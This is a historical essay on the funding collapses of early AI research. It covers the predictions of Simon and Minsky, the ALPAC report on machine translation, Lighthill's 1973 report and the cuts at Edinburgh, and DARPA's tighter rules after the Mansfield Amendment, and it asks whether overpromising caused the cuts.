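# Funding collapses of the AI winters and the cost of overpromising

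## How early AI research was funded and what its founders predicted

A funding collapse happens when the few sponsors of a research field withdraw most of their money within a short time, so that projects end and researchers move to other work. Artificial intelligence (AI) research, the attempt to make computers do things that seem to require human intelligence, went through several collapses between the 1960s and the 1990s. The usual explanation is that its leaders overpromised by telling sponsors or the public to expect larger or earlier results than the evidence supported. Whether that explanation is right matters to anyone who raises money based on a forecast, including many people in AI safety research today, who aim to prevent serious harm from advanced AI and often base their arguments on the prospect of rapid progress.

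An "AI winter" is a period when funding for AI research and confidence in it fall sharply. A 1984 panel of AI researchers popularized the phrase, and historians still disagree about whether it fits the 1970s.

### Who paid

AI research began with a small private grant. In September 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They were the young mathematicians John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, who had founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. They proposed to work from the conjecture that one can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the foundation's officers had doubts and made the applicants widen the list of participants. The foundation then gave $7,500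 for the 1956 meeting, mostly for the academics' summer salaries.

The military was already funding AI research. Herbert Simon, a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, and Allen Newell, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research institute set up by the Air Force, came to Dartmouth that summer to report on the Logic Theorist, their program for proving theorems in mathematical logic. The Air Force had paid for nearly all of it. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), McCarthy and Minsky started their AI project in 1957 on a verbal agreement with the head of a military-funded laboratory, who gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. Industry might have become a second source of money, but IBM became less interested, and an internal IBM report from about 1960 recommended against broad support for AI.

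The scale of funding changed in 1962, when the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (DARPA from 1972), opened its Information Processing Techniques Office, or IPTO. Its first director, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, justified AI to the military as a key to better command-and-control systems, and he defined the subject loosely enough for researchers to follow their own interests. Most of the money went to MIT, Carnegie and Stanford. At MIT, Project MAC, whose main business was letting many users share one computer, had a budget of $2.3 million a year. About a third of that went to AI, with few specific objectives, as the National Research Council notes. That share, roughly $770,000 a year, was about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant.

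In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, historian of computing Thomas Haigh writes that ARPA funded well-connected groups without formal competitive review, and that the groups did not commit to delivering anything in particular. Licklider, who had taught at MIT before joining ARPA, sent MIT a great deal of money and later returned there to run Project MAC. Haigh acknowledges that this looks cosy, but he credits the same system with spectacular early success in computer graphics, shared computing and the work that led to the internet.

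Dependence on ARPA left AI exposed. The work was concentrated in a handful of laboratories, needed large and expensive computers, and had produced nothing a company might want to sell, so the field had no other sponsor to turn to if ARPA lost interest. In Haigh's view, the field's health came to depend on convincing rich sponsors that a great success was close. Britain's counterpart to ARPA as a sponsor was the Science Research Council (SRC), a civilian body that funded most university science in the 1960s and 1970s and later commissioned the Lighthill report on AI.

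### What Simon and Minsky predicted

Simon's best-known predictions date from November 1957, in a talk that he wrote with Newell and gave to a meeting of operations researchers. The journal *Operations Research* printed it early the next year, and long extracts appear in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Simon gave four predictions a deadline of ten years:

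- A computer "will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
- A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
- A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value".
- Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements".

Simon added that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but gave no date more specific than "a visible future". He also warned that there were still very few successful programs of this kind, a caveat that people rarely include when they quote him. The chess prediction came true after forty years instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In the emails that make up Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the four predictions "a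 highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again.

In 1960 Simon went further, writing that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This is probably the most quoted early forecast, and there is some disagreement about what he meant. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original and found it less clear-cut than the quotation suggests. Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services.

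That defence seems only partly right. Simon was arguing from comparative advantage, the principle that each party does what it is relatively best at, so people could keep jobs even if machines were able to do all of them. This softens his forecast about employment but not his forecast about capability. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh quotes another passage from 1960 in which Simon expected the technical means of replacing people in "any and all human functions in organizations" to exist in much less than 25 years.

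Two of Minsky's predictions are securely attributed, but the most dramatic one may not be his. In 1961, aged 33, he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The doubtful prediction comes from a *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach (1970) reported there that Minsky had told him "from three to eight years" would bring "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being".

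Minsky denied making the statement quoted in *Life*, and historians of the field report that he wrote a rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the reporter, Darrach, who misspelled the robot's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that a machine that could barely manage a straight corridor had the makings of a lunar explorer. One of the Stanford researchers said that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place. But the rebuttal has not been found, and the evidence for Minsky's more cautious views, a joke that success might take "four to 400 years", dates back only to 1981. It is safest to judge Minsky by his 1967 statement and disregard the *Life* quotation.

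### How typical the optimists were

Muehlhauser wrote his review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that was looking into risks from advanced AI. It wanted to know whether past over-optimism should count against present forecasts. He read or skimmed several histories and traced many published predictions to their sources. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and he thinks Simon and Minsky were not the only ones who were too optimistic. For instance, the British mathematician I.J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to take over the hardest problems in science would arrive in 1978.

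But most early AI publications contain no such forecast. Muehlhauser suggests that doubters may have had less reason to write their views down, which would make the printed record look more optimistic than the field was. Shannon, whose standing was probably higher than Simon's or Minsky's, wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. The earliest survey, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. When asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. By then Simon's twenty years was a minority view, though the survey doesn't show what the same people would have answered in 1960.

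The sponsors' beliefs matter more for this question. In 1960, two years before he took charge of ARPA's computing funds, Licklider published a paper citing an estimate, by a group that studied the Air Force's research needs, that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He expected people and computers to work together until then. He therefore knew of a fairly sober timetable when he built the American funding system. Muehlhauser did not study how funding responded to hype, so we cannot tell from his review whether the bold predictions brought in the money.

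At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky failed to persuade John R. Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories who disclaimed any expertise in computers, that he was too gloomy about what they could do. When Minsky offered bets on how well an existing IBM machine would one day read handwriting, Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

### Machine translation and the first collapse

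Three years later Pierce was chairing a committee on whether the government should keep paying for machine translation, or translation by computer. The Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian sponsor of university science, had supported the work for about a decade, mainly to read Russian. A demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM in January 1954 had produced clean English from simple, selected sentences, and the idea caught on with scholars and administrators. In October 1963 the agencies asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which produced *Language and Machines* (1966).

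According to Hutchins (1996) in *ALPAC*, a history of the affair, committee members David Hays and Anthony Oettinger had done machine translation research before losing faith in it. Alan Perlis worked in AI, John Carroll was a psychologist, and Eric Hamp and Charles Hockett (who soon resigned) were linguists. The committee allowed two possible reasons for public support: scientific interest, or a clear promise of early savings, better performance or meeting an operational need. It judged machine translation mainly by the second, practical reason, because practical use had motivated most of the spending.

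The results on that test were poor. The committee drew on a study in which people read Russian papers in three English versions: a human translation, raw computer output, and computer output corrected by a person. The figures below compare the two machine versions with the human one.

| Text | Less accurate by | Slower by | Comprehension lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% | 21% | 29% |
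| Physics, corrected output | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences, corrected output | 5% | 11% | 23% |

Correction also removed most of the savings. The Air Force's machine system cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, against $33 for outside translators, and took an average of 109 days to return a document. A government translation service, the Joint Publications Research Service, charged $16 per 1,000 English words and promised 50 pages in 15 days. The service had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 in a typical month, and the committee could not find anyone who was short of translations. It concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It acknowledged that a pressing need might have changed its attitude, so its decision was based on weak demand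 as well as the machines' poor results.

Hutchins accepts that the quality was bad but finds parts of the comparison unfair. The committee printed samples from four systems, two of them still experimental, beside the sentences from 1954, and invited readers to notice that the older ones read better. The 1954 system handled only a small set of sentences its builders had prepared. The committee also ignored every language except Russian and every customer except the American government.

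ALPAC still recommended funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science in its own right, along with practical improvements to human translation, including computer-made glossaries. Pierce later added a statement proposing $2.5 to $3 million a year for linguistic research at four or five centres. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's science policy committee, explained in a covering letter that people feared sponsors would read the report in isolation and cut off computational linguistics too.

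The committee put past government spending at $19,806,696, which is the source of the often repeated "$20 million". Hutchins thinks American research on machine translation received closer to $12 or $13 million. The larger total includes $1.36 million for linguistic work at the University of Pennsylvania that few people counted as machine translation even then, Air Force money that was probably spent on computer equipment, and the committee's own cost of $59,000.

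ALPAC may have been only partly responsible for the collapse that followed. Nelson (1967), reporting for the journal *Science*, wrote that the sponsors had already been growing pessimistic and cutting their funds for four or five years. The committee's own accounts only partly support this. CIA support for Georgetown stopped in 1963, and Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to about $560,000 in 1962, though it jumped to $2 million in 1964 before dropping again. NSF support was still growing when the committee began work, with listed grants adding up to about $650,000 for 1961 and about $1.5 million for 1964.

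After 1966, substantial American funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years. A few groups kept going, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975, so the common claim that all government-funded projects ended at once is probably too strong. Work also continued in Europe and Japan. The damage to the field's reputation may have been worse than the loss of money. Hutchins recalls that for years people kept quiet about an interest in machine translation.

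R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, admitted to Nelson that exaggerated claims had turned many people against machine translation, but in the same interview he predicted that it would be freely usable within four to five years. Some users were content with what they already had. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly read raw machine output, which was no cheaper than human translation but arrived much sooner. As late as 1984, a conference on computational linguistics held a panel session on when to expect the next ALPAC report.

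## The Lighthill report and the cuts to British AI research

In the early 1970s Britain had two main centres of AI research, at the universities of Edinburgh and Sussex. Edinburgh's began in 1963, when Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who was by then Reader in Surgical Science, set up a small research group in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square. Three years later the group became the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, by Williams, Galanos and Yang, reports that a large SRC grant paid for the department. Michie held the grant jointly with two recruits from Cambridge, the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins.

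Of the three men, Michie was looking for the design principles of intelligent robots, while the other two hoped that computer models would help explain the human mind. They fell out, and Gregory left for Bristol in 1970. The university then split the department into separate units within a School of Artificial Intelligence, under a steering committee, but the senior staff kept quarrelling. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, writes that the SRC learned of the discord and commissioned a review of the whole field in response. Howe took over Gregory's laboratory in 1970 and headed AI at Edinburgh from 1977 to 1996, so he saw most of this from the inside.

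Researchers at both centres wanted the council to buy them an expensive American computer, the PDP-10, because most American AI programs ran on it. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, thinks the cost worried the council, which also doubted that British AI was delivering the results its researchers had promised.

On 20 September 1971 the council's chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill, the Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge. Lighthill was known for his work in fluid dynamics and had run the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aviation laboratory. He had never worked on AI, and he agreed to spend two months on reading, letters and conversations and then describe how the field looked to a lay person. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) cites an expenses estimate in Lighthill's papers of £491.40, for 39 full days of work at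 £12.60 a day.

Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972. The SRC published it in 1973 with comments by four other scientists. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces that volume. The published text leaves out everything he wrote about particular British projects and contains no costed recommendations.

### Lighthill's argument

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by purpose. Category A was advanced automation, which covered machines that would read print, recognise speech, translate, assemble products or work out the structure of a chemical. He thought sponsors should judge it as they would any other engineering. Category C was computer-based research on the central nervous system, which he regarded as part of biology and psychology. Category B was everything in between. The letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots", and he used "robot" for any device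 or program, including a chess program, that mimics a human ability without doing a useful job.

Lighthill's scheme may have come from Michie. Agar points out that in 1965 Michie had given the SRC a drawing of the field as a dumbbell, with advanced computing at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge marked with a question mark. Agar thinks the two pictures are so similar that Lighthill must have taken his, directly or indirectly, from Michie's.

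Lighthill thought the bridge between automation and brain science deserved money only if it helped one of those fields, and he thought it had done little for either. Robots with a camera and an arm needed a great deal of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of quite different shapes, even against a plain background. After 25 years of work, the best chess programs played like a good county club player. General problem-solving programs had disappointed whenever people tried them on real problems. The programs that did work, such as DENDRAL, which inferred a molecule's structure from mass spectrometer readings, succeeded because people had built detailed knowledge of one subject into them.

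He blamed most of this on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets bigger. A program with 10 choices at every step has 1,000 possible sequences of three steps, a million of six and a trillion of twelve. In general, *n* choices at each of *r* steps give *n*<sup>*r*</sup> sequences. A machine checking a million sequences a second would finish the six-step problem in one second, the twelve-step problem in about twelve days and an eighteen-step problem in about 32,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time, so Lighthill did not expect better hardware to rescue the field.

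The usual remedy was a heuristic, a rule of thumb for deciding which choices the program should ignore. If a good rule leaves three of the ten choices at each step, the twelve-step problem shrinks to 531,441 sequences and takes about half a second. Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but he objected that people supplied them. He argued that the intelligence in a chess program therefore belonged mostly to its programmers, and that the computer contributed speed and reliability.

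Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis at MIT described a program that could hold a typed conversation about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, and it had restored some researchers' optimism. Lighthill admired the thesis and devoted a postscript to it. But he noted that a large computer with very sophisticated software had been only just enough for a slow conversation about a table top, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to block anything much wider. He counted the thesis mainly as a contribution to the psychology of language. This suited his argument, since it moved the best recent piece of bridge research into a category he already approved of.

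### The predictions of 1972

Lighthill considered judging the bridge on its results alone, because some researchers had admitted to him that their early ideas about robots were naive. But people were still making wild forecasts in 1972, so he decided it was fair and wise to check how earlier ones had turned out. "Able and respected scientists", whom he did not name, had written to him that AI was a new step in evolution. They thought an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person might be possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000.

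Lighthill, advising a sponsor of the research, used researchers' own forecasts against them, which makes this the clearest British case of overpromising doing damage. It was not quite fair to the field. Lighthill himself wrote that the most inflated public claims had gone further than most AI researchers expected, and that their failure had embarrassed those researchers. The 1972 survey of computer scientists supports him, since most respondents expected human-level machines to take more than 20 years. He therefore judged a whole category of research by forecasts that probably only a minority held.

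Lighthill's own forecast was more cautious. He reported that people who had studied the problem-solving work generally concluded that no general system that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge would arrive in the twentieth century, and they were right. However, he also refused to let speculation about the years after 2000 influence a decision in 1972, so research that needed thirty years to produce results would fail his test, however good it was.

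Lighthill told the people who controlled research funding that he expected AI to split over the next 25 years, with the useful parts joining engineering or biology. He expected research meant to bridge the two to lose prestige and, as a result, funding.

### How the replies hold up

Stuart Sutherland, a professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, made the most important objection. He thought B should stand for "basic" research, because the work had its own aim of finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour and what principles they share. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels. He wrote that the bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight is the science of aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, and that the equivalent science of intelligence was still primitive. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) explained this goal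 more fully, describing AI as the search for a systematic theory of intelligent processes wherever they occur.

John McCarthy, by then at Stanford, agreed with them. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, his 1974 response to the SRC volume, he wrote that Lighthill's three categories left out AI's main scientific activity, the study of problem solving apart from both applications and brains.

This objection seems right. Lighthill left a theory of intelligence out of his scheme without arguing that it was impossible or worthless, and this omission was bound to make the bridge look aimless. Still, a field can have a good aim and make little progress towards it. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who basically agreed with Lighthill, accepted that AI had produced at least one general principle, a theorem about guided search, but doubted there were many more to find.

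The defenders did less well when they listed AI's useful by-products. Sutherland and Michie credited AI with several programming techniques and languages, including list processing, a way for programs to store and rearrange symbols without planning the memory in advance. Needham replied that some of the ideas were older than AI or had developed outside it. He had come across one of Sutherland's "recent insights" about language sixteen years earlier, and it was not new then. McCarthy conceded much of this. He thought people with no interest in AI could have produced most of what others had borrowed from it, including his own language LISP. Lighthill had in any case already praised the languages.

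Sutherland and McCarthy objected that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and that heuristics existed to control it. They were correct, but this answered only part of Lighthill's point. Sutherland acknowledged that nobody could yet see how to make a program invent its own heuristics, and without such a program each new subject would need its own team of human experts. He agreed with Lighthill about the state of the art but, unlike Lighthill, did not think it was a reason to stop.

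McCarthy rebutted Lighthill successfully on some details. Lighthill had contrasted AI with automatic landing, where conventional control engineering had produced a system with a certified failure rate below one in ten million. McCarthy replied that the system relied on radio signals and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear, and that landing on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows on it would need AI. He also corrected Lighthill on chess. Programs usually lost because they had failed to examine the right line of play, whereas Lighthill thought their skill lay in how they scored positions.

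Sutherland answered that failed forecasts had no bearing on the value of what researchers had achieved. This is hard to dispute as a point about science, but a sponsor also has to decide how far to believe the next proposal, and a record of bad forecasts is relevant to that decision. McCarthy came close to admitting this. In a section of his review headed "Did We Deserve It?", he wrote that the inventors of some general problem-solving schemes had published predictions with dates, which failed because the schemes did not work as hoped. He wished such people would express their hopes more cautiously. He also complained that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and then reported the feat without explaining the mechanism. McCarthy himself had bet £250 that chess programs would play much better by 1978, and he lost.

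Michie's complaints were mainly about procedure. He said that Lighthill had not asked leading Americans such as McCarthy and Marvin Minsky for their opinions, and had listed them among his sources only because he had read their papers. Agar lends this some support, since the people he names from Lighthill's list of people to approach were all at British institutions. But Michie's account of Lighthill's visit to Edinburgh changed. In 1973 he implied that Lighthill had not asked to see the robot research. By 1990 he remembered that Lighthill had asked to see the robot but did not want anyone to operate or explain it.

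Lighthill had made himself easy to criticize by suggesting that men build robots to make up for being unable to give birth. Sutherland observed that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

But taken together, the replies did not defend Edinburgh. Longuet-Higgins, one of its founders, sided with Lighthill on most points. He thought the main justification for AI was what it could reveal about human thought, though he had some sympathy with Sutherland's idea of basic research. Sutherland thought Britain had little first-class basic AI and that much of the work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. He wanted generous support for the few good people, an American computer and more training, but advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million at once because there were too few able researchers to use it. Michie, who ran the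 oldest AI group in Britain, rejected this and pointed to a favourable assessment by Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute. He was the only one of the four contributors who thought British AI was in good shape.

### The televised debate

The argument then moved to the BBC television series *Controversy*, which put a speaker with a provocative thesis in front of a panel of opponents and an audience at the Royal Institution in London. Cole (2017) describes the format as novel for showing scientists disagreeing face to face. Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot is a mirage. The programme listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, names Gregory, McCarthy and Michie as his opponents. *BBC TV* (2017), by AIAI, the Edinburgh institute that put the recording online, dates the programme to June 1973.

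In *Outline of Debate Presentation*, McCarthy (1973) planned to argue, as he had in his review, that intellectual mechanisms are worth studying for their own sake. He wrote that researchers choose chess for the same reason geneticists choose fruit flies over elephants. He also listed "legitimate beefs" against his own field, the first being that most experimenters did not try to contribute to a theory.

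In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (1990), McCarthy recalled an exchange with Lighthill that the BBC cut from its broadcast. McCarthy had told him that physicists had studied turbulence, the irregular motion of fluids, for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Because Lighthill was one of the world's authorities on fluids, McCarthy expected the comparison with AI to win the point. Lighthill answered that it was time to give up on turbulence too. McCarthy was "completely floored", and regretted the cut because the exchange would have helped viewers judge how readily Lighthill gave up on a science.

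McCarthy (1974) confirmed the substance of this account, in milder terms, in a letter to the producer within months of the broadcast. He wrote that Lighthill had called hydrodynamics "to some extent played out", described the cut to the broadcast as a minor grumble and said the editing was fair. Even this version suggests that part of Lighthill's pessimism about AI came from a general impatience with slow basic science.

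### What British AI lost

Freddy, Edinburgh's best-known robot, used a camera and a mechanical hand to pick parts out of a heap and assemble simple wooden models. In *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, Michie (1990) calls the end of support for Freddy an axing and dates it to February 1973. He dates the publication of Lighthill's survey to April, so by his account support ended before the public could read the case for ending it. Williams and colleagues give the dates of Freddy II, the second version of the robot, as 1973 to 1976. Both accounts could be right if the sponsor withdrew in 1973 and the team kept working with what it had, but neither source explains the difference.

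It is also unclear how much money the SRC withdrew. Howe, Michie, and Williams and colleagues all describe a lean decade but give no spending figures, so the size of the loss has to be judged from what happened to people and departments.

Edinburgh's university court set up a committee under Norman Feather, which proposed in 1974 to keep AI research but scrap the School. A single Department of Artificial Intelligence replaced the School, headed by Bernard Meltzer, a specialist in automated reasoning. Michie got a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. By 1979 the new department had only four academic staff.

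That number overstates the effect of the council's cuts. Howe records that two prominent members, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, moved to Edinburgh's computer science group in 1979, so some of the missing staff were still at the university. The robotics and psychology groups had also lost their leaders through the reorganisation. The department did good work in these years. David Warren built a widely used version of Prolog, a language for writing programs as logical statements, and in 1974 the staff began teaching undergraduates, which their predecessors had not done.

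Emigration was probably the more serious loss. Michie wrote that most of the AI scientists who lost their livelihoods found jobs overseas, and that the most gifted were the most likely to leave because they were the easiest to employ elsewhere. He gave no figures, and his own laboratory had suffered most, but nobody in the 1990 exchange seems to have denied that people left.

Howe and Chilton Computing both describe a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics that lasted about a decade. Howe calls this an AI winter, a label that Haigh rejects for the 1970s.

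The recovery came with the Alvey programme, which the government launched in 1983 in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Edinburgh's department grew from 4 academic staff to 15. Yet Alvey's officials called the subject "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". Michie, who thought the words "artificial intelligence" were still officially discredited, saw the new name as a way to fund adventurous software research without seeming to revive the "bridge" category that Lighthill had criticised. He believed the name affected which research received support, since logic programming could pass as ordinary computing and was funded, while machine learning research was hard to fit in.

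Howe's history allows a less dramatic reading of the name "knowledge-based systems". He explains it as a term for work that combined AI methods with methods from computer science and engineering, and he thinks the damage from Lighthill's verdict had already faded by 1983 because of successful applications. Michie offered his own explanation of the name only tentatively. Still, the programme conspicuously avoided the older term even though it paid for so much AI.

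### Whether Lighthill helped, and whether he made himself right

In October 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI and recommended, among other things, a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. The next month Lighthill wrote to the council's chairman, John Kingman, in a letter that Agar found among his papers. He claimed the changes following his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", because they let the university get on with its main AI research while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He said the university's former principal, Michael Swann, agreed.

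This is partly right. The reorganisation separated people who could not work together, and the Prolog research and the undergraduate courses came afterwards. But it is odd to claim that a department was flourishing in the same weeks that two reviewers, one of whom had supported Lighthill in 1973, found that it needed more people and equipment. Splitting up a quarrelsome school also did not require declaring its main line of research a failure.

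*Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990), an article in *Knowledge Engineering Review* by the former civil servant Martin Lam, reviewed Lighthill's verdict with hindsight. In a passage that Michie quotes, Lam ruled out that the verdict had been self-fulfilling. So much AI research had gone on in other countries that British cuts could not explain any failure of the bridge everywhere.

Michie thought this missed the point. Cutting the field's funding in Britain might well do no harm to America or Japan, he replied, but Lighthill had been advising a British sponsor and had meant to make British AI healthier. Britain then lost people in whom it had invested for ten years. Michie also objected to Lam's suggestion that the scientific establishment had gone along with the verdict. Some of its members had disagreed, among them Eric Eastwood, chief scientist of the General Electric Company and a member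 of the SRC's governing council.

They were arguing about different predictions. Lighthill's verdict on what AI could achieve anywhere was not self-fulfilling. Michie's own figures support Lam on this point, since in 1973 he had put the American effort at no less than twenty times the British one. McCarthy, a critic of the report, also doubted that it had done much harm outside Britain. But Lighthill had also predicted that bridge research would lose prestige and then funding, and in Britain that came true quickly, partly because of his report.

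Michie and Lam also disagreed about the choice of Lighthill as adviser. Michie thought it typical of Britain to consult an expert from another field, and contrasted Lighthill with ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, and his committee. The contrast fits the committee better than Pierce, who had disclaimed any expertise in computers a few years earlier. In a rejoinder printed with the other *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, Lam defended Lighthill as an "inside-outsider" whose background made him better qualified than most such appointees.

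### Overpromising and the rival explanations

Failed predictions clearly hurt British AI. Lighthill drew some of his strongest evidence from them, and the council seems to have had them in mind before he started. But they do not explain why only one part of the field suffered. Lighthill called machine translation the most notorious disappointment of all, and wrote that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". Both belonged to automation, which he continued to support. Although he said that people had promised even more for robots, a sponsor who simply wanted to punish broken promises would have started with translation and speech.

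Lighthill's idea of useful science explains the difference better. Agar argues that throughout his career Lighthill believed the best research stays close to practical problems. His paper on the noise that moving air generates founded a new branch of acoustics, but he held it back for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. With these convictions, he would probably have distrusted basic research on intelligence even if nobody had made forecasts about it. In a 1986 interview that Michie quotes, Lighthill said he had wanted to damp down enthusiasm for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists. That objection has much more to do with how the field was organised than with broken promises.

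Lighthill's standard should have counted partly in Michie's favour, because in 1969 Michie and Howe had founded a company to sell POP-2, a programming language developed in their department. It may have been the world's first company to come out of an AI laboratory. Agar wonders whether Lighthill knew of this side of Michie's work or chose to ignore it.

The council's role is harder to measure. Agar shows that it gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, so the report was less independent than it appeared. Bushell calls the steer "quite a strong" one, but he relies on Agar for this, so his account doesn't corroborate Agar's. Lighthill's conclusions fit what he had long believed, so he might have reached them without the steer, and the council may have influenced the outcome most by choosing him.

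The SRC also had advice from its own Computing Science Committee, whose review, published in June 1972, picked out machine intelligence as one of three long-range topics for increased support. Michie maintained that the council never formally withdrew from that policy. By his account, Flowers read a draft of the review and then personally commissioned Lighthill, whose report was never referred to the council's governing body. Michie stood to gain from the review, and Longuet-Higgins called its list of machine intelligence topics an unlikely assortment. But the review matters for judging the role of overpromising, because the committee's computer specialists had lived through the same failed forecasts as Lighthill and still recommended more money.

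The quarrels at Edinburgh help explain why the council looked elsewhere for advice. Howe says they led directly to the review. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill expressed satisfaction that Michie had been sidelined, which suggests that the quarrels were still on his mind ten years later. They also left the laboratory without a united defence when it needed one. Agar cites the historian James Fleck, who found that other Edinburgh departments, which had heavy teaching loads, resented the AI group for its publicity and its freedom to do research. Some of that publicity came from bold claims about intelligent machines, so overpromising may have lost the group support within the university as well as at the council.

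## DARPA's tighter rules for AI research, 1969 to 1977

British AI lost its main sponsor's confidence within about two years, while the tightening in the United States took most of a decade. The American changes began with how the Defense Department managed research in general, rather than with a judgment of AI.

Before the rules tightened, the American laboratories were in an unusually comfortable position. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University (the Carnegie Institute of Technology until 1967) recalled of ARPA's support in the 1960s, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002), IPTO could approve a proposal in weeks or even days, and gave at least three university centres generous contracts at three-year intervals. IPTO's managers compared projects and, by their own account, were ruthless about dropping weak ones, but a laboratory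 in good standing rarely had to justify its work to outsiders.

### Roberts gives AI its own budget line

Lawrence Roberts became director of IPTO in 1969. He had studied at MIT and then worked at its Lincoln Laboratory, where he grew frustrated that nobody outside his group used its research. He felt they were "probably twenty years ahead of what anybody was going to use". In 1966 he went to Washington to work on the ARPANET, the network of research computers that led to the internet. IPTO usually contacted suitable researchers directly, but Roberts advertised the main contract for the network and took bids.

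Until then, much of the money for AI had come through larger projects such as MIT's Project MAC. According to the National Research Council, Roberts set up a formal AI programme, divided it into subprogrammes and gave it a separate line in the budget. Officials in the Defense Department and the White House, as well as members of Congress, could now see what AI cost, and IPTO had to tell them what it was for. The office passed this pressure on to the laboratories, asking them for interim reports and more tangible results. Researchers began to feel constrained, and the National Research Council considers that feeling justified to some extent.

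A budget line is not a cut, however, and two years later Roberts used his new programme to start a large project on speech.

### The Mansfield Amendment

During the Vietnam War, many Americans worried that the military had too much power over university science. Congress responded with an amendment named after Senator Mike Mansfield, which became section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969). It barred the Defense Department from spending the act's money on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

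The act containing the restriction became law on 19 November 1969. The National Research Council's history gives the correct year, but Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, dates the legislation to 1973. The restriction covered only the money that the act authorized, for the fiscal year ending in June 1970.

Congress soon softened the test. Section 204 of *Public Law 91-441*, approved on 7 October 1970, required only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", and it let the Secretary of Defense decide whether a project had one. The new rule was wider in one respect, because it applied to the department's funds under any act and so did not lapse with the fiscal year. But little computing research would probably have failed it. In the next section, Congress called for more government support for basic science, with a larger share going through the NSF.

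These dates weaken a popular explanation for an AI winter in the 1970s. Congress had relaxed the strict test more than three years before the collapse, which people usually date from 1974. The test would fit that timing neatly if Congress had imposed it in 1973.

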